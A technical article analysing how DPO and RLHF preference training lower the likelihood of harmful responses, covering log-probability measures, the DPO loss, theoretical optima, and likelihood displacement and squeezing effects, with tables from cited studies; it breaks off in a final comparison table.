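# How much preference optimization lowers the likelihood of harmful responses

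## Log-probabilities, preference training and what is being measured

Preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt, a chosen response that a person or another model judged better, and a rejected response judged worse. Training then shifts the model's probabilities towards the chosen response. Developers use the method for tone, accuracy and helpfulness, and also for safety, where the chosen response is often a refusal and the rejected one helps with something dangerous. The two best-known versions are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO).

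Preference optimization usually makes harmful responses less likely in some sense. How much less likely is hard to say, partly because "the likelihood of harmful responses" can refer to several quantities, which can differ by many orders of magnitude in the same model.

### How a model scores a whole answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) derive this formula from the chain rule of probability in the textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models*, so it is exact.

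The product of many probabilities below 1 quickly becomes very small. A 200-token answer in which each token has probability 0.5 has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, which is below the smallest positive number that a standard 32-bit format can hold. Practitioners therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. A fall of 1 nat divides a probability by about 2.72, a fall of 4.6 nats by about 100, and a fall of 20.7 nats by about a billion.

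Suppose someone asks a model for help with a scam, and consider the five-token answer "Sure, here is how". The probabilities below are invented. (A real answer would go on for longer, and its end-of-text token would count too.)

| Token | Probability given what came before | Log-probability (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.02 | −3.91 |
| , | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| here | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| is | 0.50 | −0.69 |
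| how | 0.40 | −0.92 |
| Whole answer | 0.00216 | −6.14 |

The model would write these words about once in 460 tries. Most of the improbability comes from the first token; once the model has written "Sure", the rest is fairly likely.

Perplexity expresses the same information per token. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability, here exp(6.14 / 5) ≈ 3.41. The model is therefore about as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing evenly among 3.4 options. Dividing by length makes short and long texts comparable, but it can also make a large change in probability look small. If training cuts the probability of "Sure" from 0.02 to 0.0002, the log-probability of the five-token answer drops by 4.6 nats and its perplexity rises from 3.4 to 8.6. A 200-token answer with the same first token also drops by 4.6 nats and becomes a hundred times less likely, but its perplexity rises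 by only 2.3%.

The researcher computes these log-probabilities on a text that already exists. At each step, the model receives the true preceding tokens, and the researcher records the probability it assigns to the next token of the text, a procedure called teacher forcing. In free generation the model writes its own answer, so a harmful text with a low score may never appear, or a different harmful text may appear in its place.

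### The order of training, and what a safety pair looks like

Preference training comes late in a language model's training. *The Post-Training Frontier*, a Stanford lecture (Sharma, 2026), gives the usual order: pre-training on very large amounts of mostly internet text, mid-training on less data from more targeted domains, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a small curated set of example answers, and then reinforcement learning from human feedback. DPO can replace that last stage.

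SFT raises the probability of the answers in its training data, which can include refusals. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Post-training*, describe work by Bianchi and colleagues in which 500 safety examples, mixed into a large instruction dataset, were enough to make models substantially less harmful. A model may therefore already refuse many harmful requests before preference training, and any drop in harmful responses from preference training adds to the drop from SFT.

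One request in that work was for a list of ways to embezzle money, and the safe answer was to refuse and point out that embezzlement is a serious crime. A typical safety pair could be made by adding an answer that lists the ways, with the refusal as the chosen response and the list as the rejected one.

RLHF and DPO use such pairs differently. In RLHF, the SFT model generates pairs of answers, people pick the better one, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). The language model then generates new answers and is trained to increase their reward, with a penalty for drifting from the SFT model. DPO trains the language model directly on the stored pairs, without a reward model or newly generated answers.

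The effect of preference training also depends on where the preference pairs come from. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) defines on-policy pairs as ones that the model itself wrote, either in its current state or at a recent checkpoint. Off-policy pairs come from elsewhere, such as a public dataset of other models' answers. The model had a real chance of writing an on-policy rejected response, but an off-policy one may have been very improbable from the start. Its log-probability can then fall by many nats with little effect on the model's behaviour, because the response had almost no probability to lose. This seems especially likely with safety data, since a model that mostly refuses will rarely write its own harmful examples.

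*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) trained several models for two rounds on each combination of on-policy and off-policy data and found that the better choice depended on the model and its stage of training. Off-policy pairs worked better for Phi-2, which the study places at an early stage, and on-policy pairs worked better for Llama-3, which it places later. If a model has not yet been trained on the kind of text in the pairs, Rafailov and colleagues' remedy is to run a round of SFT on the chosen responses first.

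### The DPO loss

For a prompt x with chosen response c and rejected response r, the loss is

L = −log σ( β · [ (log π(c|x) − log π_ref(c|x)) − (log π(r|x) − log π_ref(r|x)) ] )

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy that serves as the baseline. Each response's change, in nats, is its log-probability under π minus its log-probability under π_ref. Subtracting the rejected response's change from the chosen response's change and multiplying by β gives the margin. The function σ maps the margin to a number between 0 and 1, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that number, so the loss shrinks as the margin grows.

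By default the reference model is the model as it stood just before DPO began, according to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used implementation. β fixes how strongly training holds the model to that reference. With a small β, a given margin takes a larger change in nats. Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, another practical guide, suggests starting at 0.1 and describes higher values as more conservative. (β also determines how far the loss would push in theory, a calculation that needs some care of its own.)

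Suppose β is 0.1. At the start neither response's log-probability has changed, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response then gains 2 nats and the rejected one loses 18, the margin is 0.1 × 20 = 2 and the loss is 0.13. If the chosen response instead loses 10 nats and the rejected one loses 30, the margin and loss are the same, because the formula depends only on the difference between the two changes.

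*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) frames the problem as one of where probability goes. A model's probabilities sum to 1, so any probability the rejected response loses must go to other responses, and the margin does not determine which ones. It could go to the refusal, an unrelated answer or a different harmful one. Hugging Face notes that in practice DPO typically widens the margin by making rejected responses less likely rather than by making chosen ones more likely.

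The pressure also weakens as training succeeds. Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient from each pair is scaled by σ(−margin), which is 0.5 at the start and about 0.12 at a margin of 2. This factor never reaches zero, so with enough passes over the same data, the likelihood of a rejected response can keep falling well after the model has almost no chance of generating it.

### Three meanings of "likelihood of harmful responses"

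A researcher who reports that harmful responses became less likely could mean:

- the **single-text probability**, i.e. the probability of one particular harmful answer, word for word;
- the **group probability**, the summed probability of that answer and others close to it, such as rewordings;
- the **total harmful probability**, the summed probability of every harmful answer the model could give to the prompt.

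DPO's loss contains only single-text probabilities. What users care about is the total.

Preference training can change the probability of a particular harmful response much more than the probability of responding harmfully at all. Suppose, as a toy example, that a model answers a prompt harmfully 10% of the time. Every harmful answer is 200 words long, and the model picks each word from two equally likely synonyms, so there are 2²⁰⁰ different texts with the same harmful meaning. One of them is the rejected response in a DPO pair. Training lowers the probability of each of its words from 0.50 to 0.45 and raises the probability of each synonym to 0.55.

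| Quantity | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rejected text itself | 6 × 10⁻⁶² | 4 × 10⁻⁷¹ | 1.4 billion-fold |
| All texts matching it in at least 120 of 200 places | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | about 200-fold |
| All harmful answers | 0.10 | 0.10 | none |

The rejected text's log-probability fell by 21 nats, which would look like a large improvement on a training chart. But a user would notice no change, because the model still gives harmful answers 10% of the time, in slightly different words. The text made entirely of the other synonyms became about 190 million times more likely.

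Lowering each token's probability by only 10% makes a 200-token response about a billion times less likely. But the rejected response, like nearly any long text, already had almost no chance of being generated word for word, so this removes very little probability.

If training in the toy example instead leaves the synonyms alone and cuts the chance of starting a harmful answer from 10% to 0.1%, every harmful text loses 4.6 nats. That is much less than 21, but users now get a harmful answer once in a thousand tries instead of once in ten. This is reweighting, in which the model starts harmful answers less often but continues them as before once it has started. Suppression lowers the probability of the tokens in the harmful answers themselves, so that they become unlikely even after a harmful opening. A figure in nats for a whole response does not distinguish reweighting from suppression.

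The toy example is contrived. Real networks use the same parameters for similar texts, so lowering the probability of one text will usually change the probability of similar texts too, and only experiments can show in which direction. Similar texts don't always move together. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) used DPO to train Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" on a single prompt. The probability of "Yes", the chosen response, fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs. The tokens that gained probability included lower-case "yes" and "Yes" with a leading space, which the model treats as separate tokens. Someone tracking only the exact token would have concluded that the model had stopped agreeing.

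The three quantities also differ in how hard they are to measure. Teacher forcing gives the exact probability of a single text in one pass through the model. Measuring the group probability requires deciding which texts count as similar and then scoring a sample of them. The total probability is the hardest to measure. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the sum of the probabilities of all harmful leaves on a tree in which every branch is a possible next token and every leaf is a complete answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and answers of up to 200 tokens, the tree has about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ leaves, which is too many to add up.

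An alternative is to sample answers, have a judge label them, and count the harmful ones. This works well only when harmful answers are common. Under the standard confidence interval that Nazeri and colleagues discuss, 1,000 samples with no harmful answers establish, with 99% confidence, only that the total probability of a harmful answer is below about 0.53%. The result also depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less frequent. For one prompt and model, Nazeri and colleagues found no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0.

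*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses fewer samples to estimate the total probability of a harmful answer. It samples answers from a version of the model deliberately made less safe, then weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. This method can estimate totals of around 1 in 10,000 from about 500 samples. The weights are calculated from the probabilities of individual texts, but estimating the total from them requires a large, representative sample of harmful answers, so the probability of one rejected response is very little help.

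## How large a drop the training objectives call for

In theory, the size of the drop depends on β and on how often annotators prefer the refusal. At common settings, the theoretical drop is so large that a training run is unlikely to produce all of it.

### The optimum that RLHF and DPO share

RLHF trains the model to maximize

E_π[ R(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

R(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model π has moved from the reference model π_ref. It is the average, over responses sampled from π, of how many nats more likely each response is under π than under π_ref.

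Rafailov and colleagues derive the best possible π. Dividing the objective by β turns it into the average of R/β − log(π/π_ref), which is the same as the average of log[ π_ref · exp(R/β) / π ]. Now let Z(x) be the sum of π_ref · exp(R/β) over all responses, and define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective then equals log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the optimum. It assigns each response its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

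The rewards are inferred from comparisons, usually under the Bradley–Terry model, in which annotators prefer response c to response r with probability σ(R(c) − R(r)). If they prefer the refusal to the harmful answer 95% of the time, the refusal's reward is higher by ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19, or about 2.94. The normalizing constant Z cancels in the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, so the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the harmful answer against the refusal by exp(−2.94/β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty.

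| Annotators who prefer the refusal | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.017 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 95% | 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.0028 | 0.053 |
| 99% | 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization. For a 95% preference, the theoretical drop at 0.1 is more than ten billion times as large as at 0.5.

If all harmful answers get the same reward and all safe answers get another, the same factors apply to the total probability of harmful answers. If that probability starts at 10%, it would end at about 0.6% with β = 1, at 0.03% with β = 0.5, and at 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ with β = 0.1.

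The penalty for diverging from the reference model allows such a large drop because the KL divergence is averaged over the trained model's responses, so those it has stopped writing hardly count. Removing the harmful 10% and scaling up the rest in proportion gives a KL divergence of only ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.105 nats. At β = 0.1 the penalty is about 0.01, while average reward rises by about 0.29. The penalty discourages adopting responses that were unlikely under the reference model far more than it discourages dropping ones the model used to give.

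DPO has the same optimum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an account of deep learning theory, describes DPO as the same result in reverse, because the reward for which a model is optimal can be recovered from the model's probabilities. Solving the formula for the reward gives R = β · log(π*/π_ref) + β · log Z. Z cancels in the difference between two rewards, and substituting that difference into the Bradley–Terry model gives the DPO loss. The margin is therefore DPO's estimate of the reward gap, and it should settle at 2.94 when one response is preferred 95% of the time.

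This equivalence holds for ideal data, with enough labels to reveal the true preference rates. It also provides little information about responses that the reference model almost never writes. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that the implied reward is poorly calibrated where the reference probability is small, which would be the case for many harmful answers taken from other models.

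### When every annotator agrees

If annotators always prefer the refusal, no finite reward gap fits their preferences, because σ reaches 1 only when the gap is infinite. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the optimal probability of the rejected response is then zero for any positive β.

At a 95% preference, the other 5% of labels mark the harmful answer as chosen and push the margin back down, and the two pushes balance at a margin of 2.94. But a real dataset may contain only one label for each pair, which leaves no dissenting label to push back. Even with three labels and a true preference of 80%, all three annotators will pick the better response about half the time. Safety pairs are probably more likely than most to get unanimous labels, since few annotators would prefer instructions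 for a crime to a refusal.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, work out what DPO converges to when no response appears as both chosen and rejected and the model can adjust each response's probability separately. The loss then reaches its lowest value whenever the probabilities of the rejected responses go to zero and those of the chosen responses stay above zero, however slightly. Nearly all the probability can therefore end up on responses that were never in the training data. β affects how fast the model converges but not what it converges to. Real networks can't adjust every response separately, though Fisch and colleagues argue that a model with billions of parameters and few labels per prompt comes close.

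The chosen and rejected responses also have different amounts of room to move. A probability can't exceed 1, so the chosen response can gain only a limited number of nats, while the rejected one can lose any number. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, illustrate this with a chosen response that starts at probability 0.4 and a rejected one that starts at 0.1. Here is what the loss would be at β = 0.1:

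| Chosen response | Rejected response | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (start) | 0.1 (start) | 0 | 0.69 |
| nearly 1 | 0.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.16 | 0.11 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.07 | 0.12 |
| 0.004 | 0.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.07 | 0.12 |

Raising the chosen response's probability from 0.4 to almost 1 adds only 0.09 to the margin. In the last row, the chosen response has become a hundred times less likely, and the loss is the same as if its probability had not changed. A long refusal starts at a much lower probability and has more room to rise, but its gain is still limited. The loss can't fall below zero, but the margin has no upper limit, so making the rejected response less likely always brings the loss a little closer to zero.

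Cho and colleagues also note that the derivative of the loss with respect to the rejected response's probability contains a factor of 1/π(r|x), which grows without bound as that probability approaches zero. I don't think this implies that the updates to the network also grow without bound, because training changes the probabilities only through the scores they are computed from.

 The factor cancels when the gradient passes through to those scores.

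The loss also doesn't guarantee that the rejected response becomes less likely, since the margin can grow when both responses' likelihoods rise, as long as the chosen one's rises more. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* warns that unsafe responses could become more likely in this way.

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, calculate the effect of one small DPO step. Let a and b be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. The step changes the chosen log-probability in proportion to |a|² − a·b and the rejected one in proportion to a·b − |b|². When the two responses are similar, a·b can exceed |a|², and both responses become less likely, as happens in many ordinary DPO runs. The chosen log-probability minus the rejected one changes in proportion to |a − b|², which is never negative, so a small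 enough step can't reduce this difference.

Jian and colleagues state a similar guarantee for raw probabilities, but it can fail. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the probability of "Yes" fell nearly to zero, while the probability of "No" could fall by at most 0.01.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' remedy is identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces DPO's loss with a squared distance from a fixed target. Training aims to raise the chosen response's log-likelihood relative to the rejected one's by 1/(2β), or 5 nats at β = 0.1. This makes the rejected response about 150 times less likely relative to the chosen one, even when annotators agree unanimously. With 5% dissent, the target drops only to 4.5 nats, whereas DPO's drops from infinity to 29. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) likewise prefers IPO because DPO's implied reward has no bound and can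 overwhelm the KL term. But IPO sets the same target for every pair, and *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that this strengthens the training signal on close calls and weakens it on clear ones, which presumably include most safety pairs.

In theory, RLHF has the same problem, since unanimous labels imply infinite rewards. In practice, the reward model underfits such labels because its outputs are finite and developers often regularize it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting keeps the final model closer to the reference model, and that DPO loses this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

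### How fast each method gets there

Even when the two methods have the same optimum, they can approach it at very different speeds. The simplest example is a model with only two possible answers, one harmful and one safe, each with its own adjustable score. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

Start with plain policy gradient, the basic form of reinforcement learning, without a KL term. Its optimum puts all the probability on the highest-reward answer, so the harmful probability p should eventually go to zero. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the update for each answer's score: its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. If the safe answer's reward is higher by D, the log-odds of the harmful answer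 fall at a rate of 2Dp(1 − p). For small p, this gives

p ≈ 1 / (1/p₀ + 2Dt)

where p₀ is the starting probability and t is the learning rate times the number of steps. The push is proportional to p, so it fades as the harmful answer becomes rare. A model can't learn from harmful answers it no longer samples. At p = 1 in 10,000, a batch of 1,000 samples has only about a 10% chance of containing one.

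DPO keeps pushing the stored harmful answer down even when the model no longer writes it. The gap between the two answers' changes, in nats, grows at a rate of 2β · σ(−margin). Once the margin is large, the gap is roughly

ln(2β²t) / β

With p₀ = 10%, D = 1 and β = 0.1, the harmful probability falls as follows:

| t | Policy gradient | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
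| 5,000 | 0.01% | 2 × 10⁻²¹ |

Under policy gradient, ten times more training makes the harmful answer ten times rarer. Under DPO with β = 0.1, the same increase eventually makes it about 10¹⁰ times rarer. At β = 1, the harmful answer's probability under DPO also falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the amount of training.

The exact numbers mean little, because t is not comparable across real training runs, and practical RLHF algorithms rescale their updates. But Mei and colleagues prove that with exact gradients the 1/t rate holds for any finite set of answers, not just two, and that no better rate is possible in general without regularization.

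They also prove that an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability, makes convergence exponentially fast, but to a softened optimum and at a speed that depends on how much probability the answers retain. RLHF's KL penalty doesn't make a rare harmful answer fall faster. In the two-answer model, it replaces D with D minus β times the fall so far, and the push is still multiplied by p. At β = 0.1 and a 95% preference, the harmful answer's optimal probability is near 10⁻¹⁴, but reaching even 10⁻¹² would take a t of more than 10¹¹, so RLHF would stop far short of its optimum.

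Policy gradient and DPO differ more when there are many possible answers. A particular 200-token harmful text may have a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, so policy gradient would practically never sample it. DPO can lower the text's log-probability directly, while policy gradient can change it noticeably only through parameters it shares with texts that the model does sample.

### Testing for reweighting and suppression

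An early version of the distinction between reweighting and suppression appears in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which discusses whether RLHF teaches a model new skills or focuses it on a subset of what it already does. In its experiments, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The paper suggests that the changes may closely resemble rejection sampling, which reweights the original model's answers by drawing several and keeping the best. But this is weak evidence about harmful text, because the KL divergence is estimated from the trained model's own samples and is barely affected by answers that model no longer gives.

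A more direct test splits a harmful response into an opening h and a continuation k:

log π(h, k) = log π(h) + log π(k|h)

Both terms can be computed by teacher forcing, for the trained model and for the reference model. Under reweighting, the first term should fall while the second stays unchanged, whereas under suppression both should fall.

Suppose training lowers the log-probability of a 200-token rejected response by 60 nats. If the entire drop falls on the first ten tokens, the model almost never opens that way anymore, but it would continue as before if someone supplied the opening. If the drop is spread evenly, each token loses 0.3 nats, so the ten-token opening becomes only about 20 times less likely and the other 57 nats come from the continuation.

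After an opening h, the shared optimum multiplies the reference probability of each continuation k by exp(R(h, k)/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the opening has already settled how harmful the response is, so that every continuation earns the same reward, the multiplier is the same for all of them and the rescaling cancels it. The continuation probabilities then equal the reference model's. If training lowers them a lot in this case, it has done something the optimum does not require.

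In *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, Young (2026) proves that the gradient of expected harm is zero beyond the harm horizon, the point in a response where its harm is settled. Likelihoods there can still change slightly, because all positions share the same weights. So the test should check for drops much larger than those in similar harmless text.

The opening also has to be long enough to rule out a safe answer, since "Sure, here is how" could still lead to advice on spotting scams. Suppose that after some opening the reference model switches to a safe answer only once in a million tries, and that annotators like this answer as much as an immediate refusal. With a 95% preference for safe answers over harmful ones and β = 0.1, the odds that a perfectly optimized model continues harmfully are still only about 1 in 6 million. If a real model continues harmfully after a short opening, it has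 probably fallen short of the optimum, perhaps because it rarely wrote such openings during training and so had little chance to learn how to continue them. A cleaner test uses an opening that already contains the dangerous information, or compares harmful continuations only with one another.

DPO on ordinary safety data could fail this test even though its ideal optimum passes. The loss pushes down the probability of the whole rejected response, regardless of the point at which harm was settled. Ideal data would include comparisons between equally harmful answers, and annotators would choose each one half the time, which would hold the answers' relative probabilities in place. A dataset that only pairs refusals with harmful answers lacks these comparisons, so nothing in its loss prevents DPO from suppressing the particular wording of the rejected response. Whether the probabilities of late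 tokens actually fall has to be measured, and the pattern can vary with the training method. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the difference between the trained and untrained models peaks near the token where the model commits to a decision and then fades.

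## Ordinary DPO runs in which chosen and rejected responses both fall

In many DPO runs, the chosen response becomes less likely along with the rejected one, even as the loss improves. Researchers call this drop in the chosen response's likelihood "likelihood displacement." The runs below use general preference data, so the effect is not limited to safety training.

### How far the two responses fall

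Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, trained GPT-2 Medium, a model with 355 million parameters, on 100 pairs from Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset. They recorded the average log-probability of whole responses, in nats:

| Epoch (pass over the data) | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
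| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

Between epochs 1 and 1,000, the average log-likelihood of the chosen responses fell by 61 nats and that of the rejected responses by 178. A typical chosen response became about 3 × 10²⁶ times less likely, and a typical rejected one about 2 × 10⁷⁷ times less likely. Neither fall removed a noticeable amount of probability, since the chosen responses started with a probability of around 10⁻¹⁰⁷.

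Developers normally train for far fewer than a thousand epochs, but more than half of the fall in the chosen responses had happened by epoch 100. Most of the fall in the rejected responses came later, when the model already separated the pairs by a wide gap.

Mouiche and Bahi found the same pattern in a more typical run. They trained Pythia-410M, a small research model, on 5,000 pairs from the same dataset for five or six epochs. The log-likelihood of chosen responses fell by 11.9 nats (about 150,000 times less likely), and that of rejected responses fell by 26.4 nats (about 280 billion times less likely). The log-likelihood of unrelated responses, which the loss did not target, fell by 27.6 nats.

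If the log-likelihood of unrelated text falls as far as that of the rejected response, a drop of 26 nats in a harmful answer is weak evidence that training affected harmful answers in particular. A researcher would need to score harmless text of similar length as a baseline.

The size of the fall varies a lot between models. On the same data, the log-likelihood of chosen responses fell by 6.2 nats in Qwen1.5-7B but only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B, and on UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, it rose by 1.1 nats in LLaMA-7B. DPO barely changed LLaMA-7B on Anthropic's data, where rejected responses fell by only 0.9 nats, so the small fall in its chosen responses doesn't show that the model is robust to the problem.

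The fall can also persist across epochs. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts and compared the probability of each of the 92,900 chosen summaries with its starting value. Their histograms show many severe falls after one epoch, and the distribution moves lower with each later epoch. Of the summaries that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63% kept falling in each of the next three. The corresponding figure for Qwen2-0.5B on UltraFeedback was only 36%.

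The model's output also got worse in the Llama-3 run. A GPT-4 judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's 51.8% of the time after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. This doesn't prove that the falling probabilities caused the decline, since overtraining could have produced both.

### The squeezing effect

If chosen, rejected and unrelated responses all become less likely, some other output must become more likely. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, looked for that output in Pythia and Qwen models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Nearly every response they tracked lost probability during DPO, including rewordings of the chosen and rejected responses. For each chosen response, they also summed the log-probabilities of the model's most likely next token at every position. This total rose from −113 to −63 nats within eight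 epochs, as the model put more probability on whatever it already favoured.

Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect and trace it to the softmax that converts a model's scores into token probabilities. Their analysis isolates the downward push on a rejected token:

1. The push lowers the rejected token's score in proportion to 1 minus its probability.
2. It also raises every other token's score, in proportion to that token's own probability. Likely tokens therefore get a large boost and unlikely ones almost none.
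3. The softmax rescales everything to sum to 1. A token gains probability only if its boost is larger than a kind of average across all tokens, so a token can lose probability even though its score went up.

Take a model with four possible outputs, and apply one gradient step of size 1 on the scores against the least likely output:

| Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
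| 0.70 | +0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.14 |
| 0.0999 | +0.0999 | 0.063 |
| 0.0001 | −0.9999 | 0.00002 |

An output gains probability here only if its boost exceeds about 0.57. Only the first output meets that threshold, and its probability rises by 0.099. The output that the step targeted supplies only 0.00008 of this gain, because its probability was already close to zero. Nearly all the rest comes from the second and third outputs, which nothing had pushed down.

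If the same step instead targets the most likely output, that output's probability falls from 0.70 to 0.59, while the second output's rises from 0.20 to 0.28 and the third's from 0.10 to 0.13. Squeezing is therefore worst when the rejected response was already unlikely, as is typical of off-policy data and probably of much safety data.

Ren and Sutherland prove that when training pushes down one output of a single softmax, that output's probability always falls and the probability of the most likely other output always rises. The effect on the remaining outputs depends on how concentrated the distribution is. If all outputs start equally likely, the lost probability spreads evenly among the others. Language models usually concentrate their probability on a few tokens, so most tokens lose probability.

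The proof leaves out DPO's upward push on the chosen response, which can greatly change the result. At the first token, both responses follow the same prompt, so the two pushes cancel except on the scores of the chosen and rejected tokens. If the chosen token is the second output in the example, its probability doubles from 0.20 to 0.40.

After the two responses diverge, the pushes no longer cancel because they act in different contexts. The push against the rejected response can then affect the chosen one through their shared parameters. Squeezing in similar contexts would lower the probability of any tokens in the chosen response that are not the model's top predictions. This plausibly explains the measured curves, but Ren and Sutherland leave the interaction between the two pushes to future work.

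An experiment tested this idea by running supervised fine-tuning on both the chosen and rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected responses were no longer unlikely when DPO began to lower their likelihood. In Qwen1.5-1.8B, the other responses then fell more slowly and the model's most likely tokens gained less probability, as the theory predicts.

When Mouiche and Bahi tried this on Pythia-410M, the log-likelihood of unrelated responses fell by 20.3 nats instead of 27.6, but that of chosen responses still fell by 12.2. Squeezing from unlikely rejected responses therefore seems to explain some of the drop for unrelated responses, but it may not be the main reason chosen responses become less likely.

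### Other explanations for the joint fall

Researchers have proposed several other causes, which *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) collects in a short review.

Jian and colleagues' formula for a small DPO step implies that both responses can fall when they are similar. Sasaki and Sato provide indirect support. They subtracted the rejected response's gradient from the chosen one's in five models with up to 9 billion parameters, and more than 90% of the entries in a representative difference were close to zero. They attribute this to tokens that the two responses share. Large overlap makes a joint fall possible but doesn't guarantee it. The review reports that Razin and colleagues, who measured similarity through the model's internal embeddings, also found evidence that similar pairs contribute more than others.

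Limited capacity could well add to the fall in large runs, because a model that trains on many pairs may be unable to raise the likelihood of every chosen response at once, and raising some may lower others. It can't be a necessary cause, because Razin and colleagues saw the likelihood of the chosen answer collapse after training on a single prompt. It also seems unlikely to explain the GPT-2 Medium result, since that model had only 100 pairs to fit and trained for a thousand epochs.

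When SFT on the chosen responses precedes DPO, those responses start out more likely and have further to fall. Ren and Sutherland found that the likelihood of responses fell faster during DPO after longer SFT. They interpret this as squeezing, since longer SFT concentrates the model's probability and makes rejected responses less likely. But Sasaki and Sato started from the public GPT-2 checkpoint, without SFT on the chosen responses, and the log-likelihood of those responses still fell by 61 nats. An SFT stage seems to make the fall worse but isn't required for it.

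**The expected log-ratio.** *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes an argument that the chosen response must become less likely. If responses y are samples from the reference model, the average change in their log-probability is

E[ log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

DPO can't raise the average log-probability of responses sampled from the reference model, because the average change equals −KL(reference ‖ trained), which is never positive. After SFT on the chosen responses, the reference model should produce text much like them, so their log-probability should also fall on average during DPO.

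The identity doesn't imply that chosen responses become less likely, because they are a selected subset of what the reference model writes. For example, a model might write answers A and B equally often before DPO trains it to write A 90% of the time. Averaged over samples from the old model, log-probability falls by 0.51 nats, consistent with the identity. But the log-probability of A, which is always the chosen response, rises by 0.59 nats. The argument is more convincing when chosen and rejected responses are of similar quality, because the chosen ones are then close to a random sample. Even then, it doesn't explain a fall as large as 61 nats.

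These explanations are compatible, and the evidence doesn't show how much each contributes. Similarity between the chosen and rejected responses seems to best explain why the chosen response becomes less likely, since it can have this effect with a single pair and no SFT. Squeezing better explains why unrelated text also becomes less likely.

### Changing the loss

Several groups have changed DPO's loss to keep the chosen response's likelihood from falling. Mouiche and Bahi's method, Gate-DPO, pushes down less on rejected responses that are already unlikely. It multiplies the rejected response's change in log-probability by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, before the change enters the loss. In one version, the gate depends on the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities. The gate is about 0.92 when that mean is 0.15, 0.5 when it is 0.10, and about 0.08 when it is 0.05.

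By counting only part of the fall in the rejected response's likelihood, the gate also keeps the margin smaller, so the upward push on the chosen response's likelihood takes longer to weaken.

They compared several losses on Pythia-410M. DPO-Shift scales down the rejected term by the same factor for every pair, IPO aims for a fixed gap, and Cal-DPO adds a term that steers each response's change towards a set value. The changes are in nats:

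| Loss | Chosen | Rejected | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | −26.4 | −27.6 |
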